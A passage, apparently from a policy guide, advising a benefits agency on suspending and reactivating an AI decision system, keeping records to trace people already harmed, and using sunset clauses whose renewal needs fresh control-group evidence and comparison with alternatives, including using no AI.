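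The agency should keep the AI's output and the reasons for each decision so it can trace people the system has already harmed, because suspending the system doesn't help them. Someone other than the manager responsible for the system should decide when to switch it back on, after a new period of silent running.

Some systems never fail badly enough to trigger a stop rule but are no longer worth using. A *sunset clause* deals with this by ending approval on a fixed date unless a named official renews it. Someone then has to justify keeping the system, whereas without the clause someone would have to argue for stopping it, usually against colleagues who have got used to it.

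The date should leave enough time to collect evidence. In Dane County, hearings in the trial began in 2017 and the final report came out in 2024, so a one-year clause would have forced a decision long before anyone knew the results. The benefits agency can investigate claims within months, so two years would probably be enough. The agency's contract with the vendor should end on the same date, or the official will have to choose between renewing the system and paying for one that nobody uses.

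Renewal could easily become a formality, so the clause should require new results from the control group and a new comparison with the alternatives, including newer models and no AI at all. If the official doesn't have those results by the deadline, the approval should lapse.
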